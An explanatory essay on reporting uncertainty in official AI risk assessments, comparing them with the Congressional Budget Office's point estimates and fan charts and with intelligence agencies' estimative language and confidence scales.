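# How Official AI Risk Assessments Should Report Uncertainty

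## What does an official risk assessment have to say about uncertainty?

In an official risk assessment, a public body, or a company answering to one, sets out what harm an activity could do, how severe that harm would be and how probable it is. Governments have long relied on these assessments for nuclear power, food safety and climate change, and they now want them for artificial intelligence. Britain founded its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. Uncertainty is part of the meaning of risk, which Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, define as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something that people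 value. An assessment that covers only severity is therefore incomplete, but the bodies that assess AI have no common convention for reporting uncertainty.

A hypothetical report to a minister contains this finding: "AI models will enable people without specialist training to shut down a regional power grid." The minister learns what could go wrong but not how likely it is. "Will" may express near-certainty, or the drafters may have cut a "could" to save space, and a 5% chance would justify a different budget from a 90% chance. The minister also cannot tell how much evidence supports the finding, since one laboratory exercise and a dozen independent ones could lead to the same wording. The finding omits whether the testers switched off the model's safeguards, whether anyone was defending the simulated grid, and by what year the models are expected to have this ability. If the engineers who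 run real grids think the testers are wrong, the minister would not know.

Real advice is usually more careful than this, though it can leave some of the same questions open. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, briefed Burnham on the danger that AI companies will use AI to build ever more capable AI. He read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times quoted it in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They made this conditional ("on the current course") and wrote that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will suffice for much more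 capable systems. But "could" fits a chance of 2% or 80%, and "highly uncertain" might describe the probability of the outcome or the quality of the evidence for it.

Burnham passed on some of this caution. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of the MPs who questioned him, he reads out the directors' view that how far the process goes "is highly uncertain". The press statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was firmer. It quotes Burnham as saying, without qualification, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

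### The basic terms

Six terms recur throughout the subject. The examples below continue the invented case of the power grid.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the assessors judge an event or claim to be | "There is a 20% chance of such an attack before 2029." |
| Confidence | How well founded the judgment is, given the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts | "We have low confidence in that figure, because it rests on one set of tests." |
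| Point estimate | A single number offered as the best estimate, without a range | "The model succeeds in 40% of attempts." |
| Interval | A range of values with a stated chance of containing the true one, or a stated rate at which the method captures it | "It succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 54%." |
| Calibrated language | A fixed set of words, each with a stated range of probability or a stated grade of evidence | "In this document, 'likely' means a probability of at least 66%." |
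| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and what happens | Of 100 events that an agency put at 70%, about 70 occurred. |

Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) gives the example of a coin that is flipped and covered before anyone sees it. The probability of heads is one half, but that figure deserves much less trust if the person who supplied the coin may be a trickster, because the coin might have two heads. The paper calls doubt about the thing itself direct uncertainty, and doubt about the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs American intelligence analysis, makes much the same distinction between the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. The distinction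 matters because a minister who reads only "unlikely" may be reassured by a judgment that next month's evidence could overturn.

Official statements on AI often give a point estimate without a range. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks which leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, but he gave no range around the five months. The AI Security Institute, summarising what appears to be the same work, wrote of a doubling "every few months" and confined the result to "our narrow cyber suite", a limit that Narayan's sentence lacks. Giving a range without a probability is only a partial improvement. India's 2014 tiger survey put the population between 1,945 and 2,491, which van der Bles and colleagues class as less precise than a confidence interval because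 readers do not learn how likely the true number is to lie inside the range.

Using calibrated language, which ties words such as "likely" to probability ranges, does not make an agency's forecasts calibrated. An agency can define "likely" precisely and still be wrong most of the time. The definitions do make it possible to check forecasts, and they have to appear with the text because "likely" means 66 to 100% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 55 to 80% in American intelligence. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts whose outcomes are known, because a single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 70%.

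### Where the uncertainty comes from

Van der Bles and colleagues list several reasons for scientific uncertainty: variation between samples or repeated measurements, flaws in measurement, limited knowledge of underlying processes, and disagreement among experts. For AI, it makes sense to widen "flaws in measurement" to include doubt about the model or method as a whole. These sources are worth separating because an assessor must respond to each one differently.

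*Chance variation* is the variation in results that remains when testers repeat the same procedure. A language model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Readers need the number of attempts and an interval, since an average can conceal most of the risk. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a convention from employment law, under which a hiring tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the ratio averages 0.85 and follows a normal curve. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of outcomes fall below 0.80. With a standard deviation of 0.10, about 31% do. If the average is 0.75 instead, the same increase in spread lowers the share of unfair outcomes from about 84% to 69%. A wider spread can therefore raise or reduce the risk, and nobody can work out which from the average alone. Wilson and colleagues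 reviewed published fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results included no estimate of variability.

Running more trials does not reduce uncertainty that comes from *limited knowledge*, meaning ignorance of how the world works or of facts that somebody could in principle find out. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes how far and how fast AI companies can automate their own research as uncertain, and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The assessor should state what is unknown and what evidence would resolve it. ODNI requires analysts to note the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would raise or lower it. Wilson and colleagues also recommend giving a range of probabilities, such as "25% to 50%" instead of "40%". This range means that the assessor believes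 the event is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as one head in one flip. They further recommend grading the underlying knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. A careful team with little data should grade its knowledge as weak, so that grade does not imply poor work.

*Doubt about the model or method* is harder to put into numbers, and it can be much larger than the uncertainty that statisticians do quantify. One household survey estimated 601,027 violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006, with a 95% interval from 426,369 to 793,663. Another estimated 151,000, with a range from 104,000 to 223,000, which does not overlap with the first. Each range described the uncertainty within one survey, and a minister who saw either alone would have thought the estimate fairly secure. AI testing can have the same problem, because a test may fail to measure the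 danger it is meant to. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argues that the field urgently needs better tools for measuring the safety of advanced systems. Until it has them, a report should describe the test conditions, state the assumptions on which the conclusion depends and explain what follows if one of them is false. Where a second method exists, the report should present its result alongside the first.

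*Disagreement among experts* often reflects other sources of uncertainty, since people fill gaps in the evidence differently, but it needs to be reported separately. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some of Barack Obama's intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%. Obama told them that it was "basically 50–50". That may have been a sensible basis for action, but it would have been a misleading report of what the officers thought, because hardly any of them held that view and a reader could not have distinguished it from a unanimous judgment of 50%. An assessment should therefore give the spread of opinion and the reasons for it.

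Expert estimates of AI risk vary very widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while many other specialists consider that outcome highly unlikely. But we can tell how far experts disagree only if they are answering the same question. Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gives a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, assuming no slowdown in development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). It would be a mistake to treat his and Irving's figures as rival estimates, because his concerns what AI would be able to do and Irving's concerns what would happen to people.

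### Four kinds of AI document

Officials and legislators meet these uncertainties in four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and in what evidence they contain.

AI safety institutes issue *test reports*, which present the results of capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks). The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evidence is experimental, as governments like to stress. The British announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promised "evidence, not speculation", but added that early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments. The main sources of uncertainty in test reports are chance variation, doubt about the method,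 and access to models. Access matters because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

*Threat assessments* come from security and intelligence agencies and concern what hostile people or states may do with AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times. This advice leaves open how likely an attack is, since a prudent government also prepares for attacks it thinks improbable. The main difficulty in threat assessments is limited knowledge, because adversaries hide their plans.

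*Synthesis reports*, written by panels of experts, summarise existing research for governments without running new tests. The leading example is the International AI Safety Report, which 30 nations agreed to support at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. According to the UK's science ministry, DSIT, Britain commissioned the report and the country's own institute hosted the secretariat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the drafting team. Such a panel has to decide what to do when its members, or the studies they read, contradict one another.

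A *regulatory risk file* is a document in which a developer describes the dangers of its own model to a regulator. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models submit these files to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Britain has no equivalent duty for such models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. Developers have a commercial interest in what their files conclude, which gives regulators a reason to ask for the uncertainty in a form that outsiders can check.

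Some documents belong to more than one of these categories. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter combined an account of present capabilities with a judgment about the future, and evidence that strongly supports the account may only weakly support the judgment.

### Why budgets, intelligence and climate science are the comparisons

Politicians who receive such documents want clear answers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan "what confidence" the government has that AI developers test their models robustly enough before release. Her question, one of several in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is fair, but the evidence may not support a short answer. Three older professions have faced the same problem for decades.

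Intelligence agencies have learned that an assessment can mislead the public when its caveats are lost. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no active weapons after the invasion. The Butler Review, an independent inquiry, found no deliberate distortion, but it concluded that the intelligence committee's warnings about thin evidence, present in the secret assessments, were not clear enough in the public version. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the review attributed part of the problem to the government wanting a document for advocacy while the committee was trying to offer a dispassionate assessment. American agencies had made a similar error in their own 2002 estimate. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress in 2004 to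 require checks on whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty.

Governments commission scientific panels to summarise large and uneven bodies of research. The IPCC's working groups cover subjects from atmospheric physics to economics, and *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common treatment of uncertainty for all of them. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* summarises the guidance's two measures as confidence, which authors express in words, and probability, which they quantify.

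Of the three professions, budget offices serve the most demanding users and have gone furthest towards giving politicians the single figure they ask for. A finance minister needs a number to set tax rates, and a legislature voting on a bill wants to know what it will cost, even when the cost depends on growth, prices and behaviour years ahead.

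## Why do budget forecasters publish a single number?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the non-partisan agency that tells the US Congress what legislation would cost. A 1974 law requires it to prepare an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO gives a point estimate rather than a range, as it explains in a primer on uncertainty (CBO, 2025).

### How CBO prices a bill

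CBO's analysts start from a baseline, a ten-year projection of federal spending and revenue that assumes current law stays in place. They then project what spending and revenue would be if the bill passed. The cost estimate is the difference between the two projections, and CBO tries to place it near the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. Both projections are uncertain, and the estimate can be further off if their errors don't cancel.

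One of the primer's cases shows when they do not. A 2024 farm bill would have capped annual increases in food benefits for poor households at the rate of consumer price inflation. The maximum benefit depends on the price of a standard basket of food, which the Department of Agriculture must re-evaluate every five years. The re-evaluation for 2022, together with the usual adjustment for inflation, raised the basket's cost by about 23%. CBO expected the re-evaluations due in 2027 and 2032 to raise costs again and had already included those increases in its baseline, so the bill's saving came largely from preventing increases that had not yet happened.

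Suppose, with invented figures, that benefits in some future year would cost $110 billion under current law and $100 billion under the bill, a saving of $10 billion. If a tenth more people claim than CBO expected, the totals rise to $121 billion and $110 billion, and the saving grows only to $11 billion. But if the re-evaluation would have added $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the saving doubles to $20 billion, although the baseline was wrong by less than a tenth. Errors that both projections share mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other, while an error in only one of them remains in full. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

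The primer groups the common sources of uncertainty under six headings.

| Source of uncertainty | Case | How CBO reached one figure |
|---|---|---|
| Broad legislative language | A 2019 bill ordered a study of the condition of all public schools but left its design open | Analysts consulted experts and assumed a sample of schools, which costs less than extensive site visits |
| Insufficient data | A 2019 bill set a royalty on gold, copper and other minerals from federal land, where the government lacks full production figures | Analysts combined national production data, an estimate for Nevada gold and maps of mines |
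| Behavioural responses | A 2012 Supreme Court ruling let states choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | Analysts estimated what share of the affected population lived in states likely to expand fully, partly or not at all |
| Budget projections under current law | The cap on food benefits | Analysts put the expected re-evaluations in the baseline |
| Varied eligible population | A 2019 law extended benefits to more veterans who had served at sea near Vietnam | Analysts started with those who had served and estimated how many were alive, ill and not yet receiving full payments |
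| Dependence on a future event | A 2023 bill created a fund for cleaning up spills of hazardous material | Analysts multiplied an expected number of spills by an average cost |

CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average cost of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million in total. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst to cost several times more. A legislator who sees only the total would not know that a few bad accidents could exhaust the fund.

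In the Medicaid case, the analysts weighed the probabilities of different outcomes before they published a middle estimate. Other cases involve a choice between readings of a text, where a middle estimate is less helpful. The Indian Health Service thought a 2019 bill on medical care for detained Native Americans could require many more clinic hours and staff. CBO read the same bill as a clarification of existing duties and estimated no significant cost. A figure halfway between the two would probably not match the cost under either reading.

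### The argument over ranges

Elmendorf (2014), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates*, a set of slides from his time as CBO's director, defended the single number mainly on practical grounds. Congressional procedure requires one. Under the pay-as-you-go law, for instance, the government keeps a running tally of how much new legislation adds to or subtracts from the deficit. Nobody could enter a range such as "between a saving of $20 billion and a cost of $30 billion" in that tally, or use it to tell whether the bill had paid for itself. (A fixed target also gives legislators a reason to shape bills around the score.) Elmendorf added that most of CBO's models do not readily produce ranges, that the research behind them provides limited information about uncertainty, and that quantifying it can take a long time.

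He also argued that ranges sometimes muddy understanding because people cite whichever part they prefer. In one of his examples, CBO had estimated that a federal minimum wage of $10.10 would reduce employment by 500,000 workers, with a likely range from a very slight decrease to a loss of one million. A supporter of the increase could cite CBO for the low end of that range, and an opponent could cite it for the high end.

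Yet CBO does publish ranges when it is not scoring a bill. Elmendorf also showed an estimate that a proposed redesign of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, would raise beneficiaries' payments by 11%. The range ran from a 2% fall to a 24% rise, so readers who saw only the central figure would not have known that payments might fall. A question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, printed in CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), cites a CBO estimate of $161 billion to $831 billion for constellations of space-based missile interceptors, a range so wide that a single number in the middle would be hard to defend.

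The best-known critic of the single number is Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, who coined the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak foundations. CBO's scores are among his main examples. In March 2010 CBO estimated that the health care reform then before Congress would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The law would change how insurers, employers, states and patients behaved, so no one could know its effect on deficits that precisely. Manski proposed that CBO give each bill a low score and a high score. If Congress needed one figure for official purposes, CBO could still use some convention to pick a number between the two.

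This seems to answer the procedural objection, since a rule that requires one number does not forbid two more beside it. The objection about time and models is stronger. Low and high scores mean little unless CBO says how likely the true cost is to lie between them, and an analyst with a few days and little research to draw on may have no good basis for estimating that. A 90% range without a good basis could itself be an example of incredible certitude. The objection that people will quote whichever end they like is a claim about how readers behave, and Elmendorf himself called for more research on it.

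Manski commented on an early draft of CBO's 2025 primer, but the agency kept its point estimates and instead added written descriptions of uncertainty. In its annual report on transparency, CBO (2026) promises that cost estimates will continue to include, where applicable, a section on specific areas of uncertainty. That section shows legislators where an estimate may be wrong, though not necessarily by how much.

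### Building a range from past errors

For the budget as a whole, CBO has a long record of forecasts that it can compare with outcomes. Demiroglu and Russek (2005), in *The Uncertainty of Budget Projections*, describe how CBO used that record to draw a fan chart, a graph whose shaded bands show the probability of different outcomes and widen further into the future. The chart was based on 23 baselines published between 1981 and 2004.

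They first removed the effect of later laws, which CBO does not try to predict. In January 1999, for example, CBO projected revenue of $2,184 billion for 2004. Later legislation, mostly tax cuts, reduced that by an estimated $271 billion, to $1,913 billion. The adjusted projection was off by 1.8% of actual revenue, compared with about 16% without the adjustment. They also left out the spending that Congress decides each year and treated interest payments separately.

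They then used a regression to split the remaining errors into a part linked to the business cycle and a part with other causes. The cyclical part grows for a few years and levels off, while the rest keeps growing. For each part they calculated a root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight, and combined the two:

total error = √(cyclical error² + non-cyclical error²)

If the two parts of the error were 6% and 8% of revenue, the total error would be 10% rather than 14%, because the parts sometimes offset each other. Finally, they assumed that errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, and they added the effect on interest payments. The 90% range then extends about 1.6 times the total error on either side of the forecast. For 2006, the range ran from a deficit of $13 billion to one of $576 billion, centred on a deficit of $295 billion. By 2010, it ran from a deficit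 of 6.5% of GDP to a surplus of 4.1%.

Only 7% of 123 past errors fell outside the range, compared with an expected rate of about 10%. This is weaker support than it looks, because Demiroglu and Russek built the range from those same errors and because a single surprise, such as a recession, can cause errors in the forecasts for several years at once.

The method works only if the future resembles the record, and the record included three recessions, compared with seven in the earlier post-war decades. Demiroglu and Russek calculated that using the volatility of the whole post-war period would widen the fan by about a tenth in the first two years and a quarter in the next three. They kept the narrower version, noting that analysts generally did not expect high volatility to return within five years, but the financial crisis came within four. For 2009, the fan ran from a deficit of 5.8% of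 GDP to a surplus of 3.1%, and the actual deficit was close to 10%. Part of the gap came from rescue and stimulus laws, which the chart excluded by design, so 2009 was an imperfect test of the method. Even so, the wider fan would have extended only to a deficit of about 6.9%.

Demiroglu and Russek also found that CBO's five-year projections from 1993 to 1999 tended to be too pessimistic, mainly because nobody had foreseen the acceleration in productivity, while those made before 1992 tended to be too optimistic. Errors can evidently run in the same direction for years, which matters for any forecast that involves new technology. A fan chart centred on the official forecast doesn't show this, because it treats a miss in either direction as equally likely. Demiroglu and Russek also ended their fan at five years, although CBO's projections ran for ten, because they had too few past errors at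 longer horizons to extend it further.

### Publishing the misses

CBO reviews its projections after every fiscal year, and AI institutes could consider doing the same with their own forecasts. CBO (2026) compared its June 2024 projections for 2025, adjusted for later laws, with the actual results. It had overestimated the deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, which is less than its average error of 1.1%. Its revenue projection was 6% too low, a typical error, and its spending projection was 2% too low, so the two errors partly offset each other in the deficit.

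The worst miss was in customs duties. CBO projected $76 billion, 61% less than the $195 billion the government collected. Nearly all of the difference came from tariffs that the Trump administration imposed from February 2025, and CBO does not try to predict such decisions. Without customs duties, the deficit error shrinks to 0.3% of GDP. CBO's usual practice is to count such policy changes as error, but it publishes the deficit error both with and without customs duties, so readers can separate poor forecasting from a change of policy. They could not do this with a single accuracy score.

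The reviews also allow a rough check of whether CBO's forecasts fall in the middle, as it intends. Such forecasts should turn out too high about half the time. CBO's revenue projections meet this standard, but it has overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time since 1985 and total spending about three-quarters of the time since 1993. These proportions may partly reflect chance, because the record is short and neighbouring years are not independent. They still suggest that outsiders should check whether CBO achieves its aim.

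Estimates for individual bills are much harder to check. Most bills never become law, and when one does, nobody can observe what the government would have spent without it.

### Fan charts in Britain

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010, also gives ministers a central figure to plan with. But it publishes fan charts around its main forecasts, with widths based on the errors in past official forecasts, and uses the same record to estimate the chance that the government will meet its fiscal targets. In March 2025, the central forecast showed the chancellor meeting her target of covering day-to-day spending from revenue by a margin of £9.9 billion, but the OBR estimated that her chance of meeting it was only slightly better than even.

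A budget office's range is probably most useful when it is used to answer the minister's question. The law requires the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and its evaluation reports examine why forecasts and outcomes differed.

The Bank of England, which forecasts inflation in order to set interest rates, began publishing fan charts in 1996. Its rate-setting committee used judgment as well as past errors to decide how wide the bands should be and whether they should lean to one side. After inflation rose far above the Bank's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In April 2024 he recommended dropping the fan charts, arguing that their conceptual foundations were weak and that the public paid them little attention. He preferred alternative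 scenarios, and the Bank has since made more use of them. In May 2025 it published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation.

Scenarios have the advantage of showing what could cause an outcome. A shaded band shows that inflation might reach 5% but not why, and a committee deciding what to do needs to know the cause. However, scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored afterwards. The OBR's method suits a target that is fixed in advance, and it needs a long run of comparable forecasts.

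### What CBO assumes about AI

Generative AI may change productivity in a way for which CBO has almost no record. In a short economic forecast in January 2026, which it called "highly uncertain", CBO (2026) listed AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. The next month, in the summary of its ten-year outlook, CBO (2026) again credited AI with faster productivity growth but gave no figure.

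AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026) reports that CBO's full outlook assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036. The think tank Third Way says this means total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together, and notes that the previous outlook did not highlight generative AI. The gain accumulates, and Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI. The reporters Lawder and Cowan present this as a setback for the Trump administration, which had cited AI's effect on productivity in arguing for lower interest rates.

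CBO gives ranges for the economy as a whole. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a roughly two-thirds chance that real GDP will grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026. The slides include similar ranges for unemployment, inflation and interest rates, but none for AI's contribution, so readers can't tell from them whether CBO considers a contribution of 0.5 percentage points, or of zero, plausible.

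The omission matters because small changes in productivity growth have large effects on the budget. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of an analysis by Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS, says that each 0.1 point of labour productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO uses a slightly different measure for AI, but the figure indicates the scale. For comparison, AEI reports that CBO expects extra growth from the entire 2025 tax and spending law to reduce deficits by $280 billion.

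Luck thinks that even 0.1 may be too much. American labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. According to Huxiu's summary, Luck attributes the rise to companies shedding workers they had kept during the pandemic. Six measures of AI's spread across industries failed to explain it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. But CBO's figure is a forecast for a decade, and a small effect by mid-2026 is compatible with a large one by 2030. The evidence against an AI boom so far therefore does little to narrow the range of possible future effects.

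CBO closed the economic forecast behind the outlook on 3 December 2025, so AI developers' achievements in 2026 could not influence it. The agency reposted the report with corrections in March and was still relying on the February projections when it answered senators in May.

CBO already has a way to show the effects of other assumptions. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026) set out four economic scenarios, each of which would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion. Elmendorf, who defended the single number in 2014, has since used scenarios for AI. The Center Square describes a paper in which he and his co-authors model four futures, from broad productivity gains to large-scale permanent job losses. Even in the most severe, they put federal debt at about 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with 175% in CBO's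 baseline.

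## How do intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence?

Intelligence analysts rarely have decades of comparable projections whose errors they can measure, as budget offices do. They may have to judge whether one government will attack another or is hiding a weapon, and few past cases closely resemble the new one. So they rely heavily on judgment and usually state its strength in words. Their version of calibrated language, which they call estimative language, grew out of a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia.

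### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which produced it. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for an internal CIA journal, Kent recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

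Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a scale to prevent this. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but dropped that version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second version had five steps: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it, because "serious possibility" implies odds without specifying them. Kent also disliked stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean about 56%, which hardly any writer intends.

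Some of Kent's colleagues resisted his fixed vocabulary. He called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician". One said that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Others valued phrases such as "may well" for a flavour that defined terms would lose. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and will take a general impression from a text, however its authors define their terms. Kent conceded this but deplored it. He also saw a flaw in his own scale, because a 30% chance of something grave deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" encourages readers to dismiss it.

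Kent gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate, and according to the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail". *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 50 expressions in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which appeared over 700 times and is not on Kent's scale.

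### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further than Kent. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how senior defence officials, chiefly Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, complained in the mid-1970s about vague phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

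In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a trial in some of its reports. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. This separated likelihood from confidence decades before American rules required it. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of short reports.

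The survey is weak evidence for using numbers. Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked the trial may have been more likely to reply. Many said the percentages had increased their confidence in the DIA's judgments, which is desirable only if that confidence was warranted. The agency had not tested whether readers understood the reports better or whether the percentages were accurate.

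The DIA kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive account of why it stopped, but thinks the main reason was that the officials who had pushed for percentages left. Some analysts had also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numerical scales. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, partly blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track its accuracy. Without a record of accuracy, nobody could check whether the percentages were well calibrated.

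### High confidence in a false judgment

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes sorted its main judgments into high, moderate and low confidence. It listed the judgment that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons under high confidence. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of either.

The "high confidence" label was a mistake because the evidence did not support it. The outcome alone does not prove this, since well-founded judgments are sometimes wrong. Much of the case on biological weapons depended on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and the CIA had not questioned. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had not adequately explained the basis for their most important judgments, including their assumptions. The estimate also lacked an explanation of what "high confidence"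 meant, according to a 2019 paper by National Intelligence University researchers that ODNI released in 2024.

American agencies can record their dissent from part of a joint estimate in a footnote or a separate passage, and three did so in this one. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's specialists in uranium enrichment, accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme but thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enrichment. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

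The version that the CIA published a few days later, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, left out most of this. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in 2004 and found that the public paper lacked many of the original's caveats, including phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions look like facts. The public paper mentioned that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes but didn't name their agency, and it omitted the Air Force's dissent entirely. Kent's office had once guarded against a similar danger by overprinting speculative tables in red with an order never to use them without the accompanying warnings.

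Keeping the dissents would have helped readers judge the nuclear claims, but it would not have corrected the claim about chemical and biological weapons, because no agency dissented from it. When every agency relies on the same weak source or the same assumption, readers can learn of the weakness only if the report describes the evidence.

### The American rules

After Iraq, Congress demanded better accounts of uncertainty. In response, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It replaced them in 2015 with a version that contains a probability scale. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of two sets of seven terms, which the table shows beside their British equivalents.

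| American terms | American range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
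| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two American sets of terms, since readers might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. Analysts who mix them must add a disclaimer.

Under a second rule, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In the invented example of an attack on a power grid, "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could mean that the evidence is thin or that the analyst suspects an attack is coming. The analyst should instead write: "An attack before 2029 is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one set of tests."

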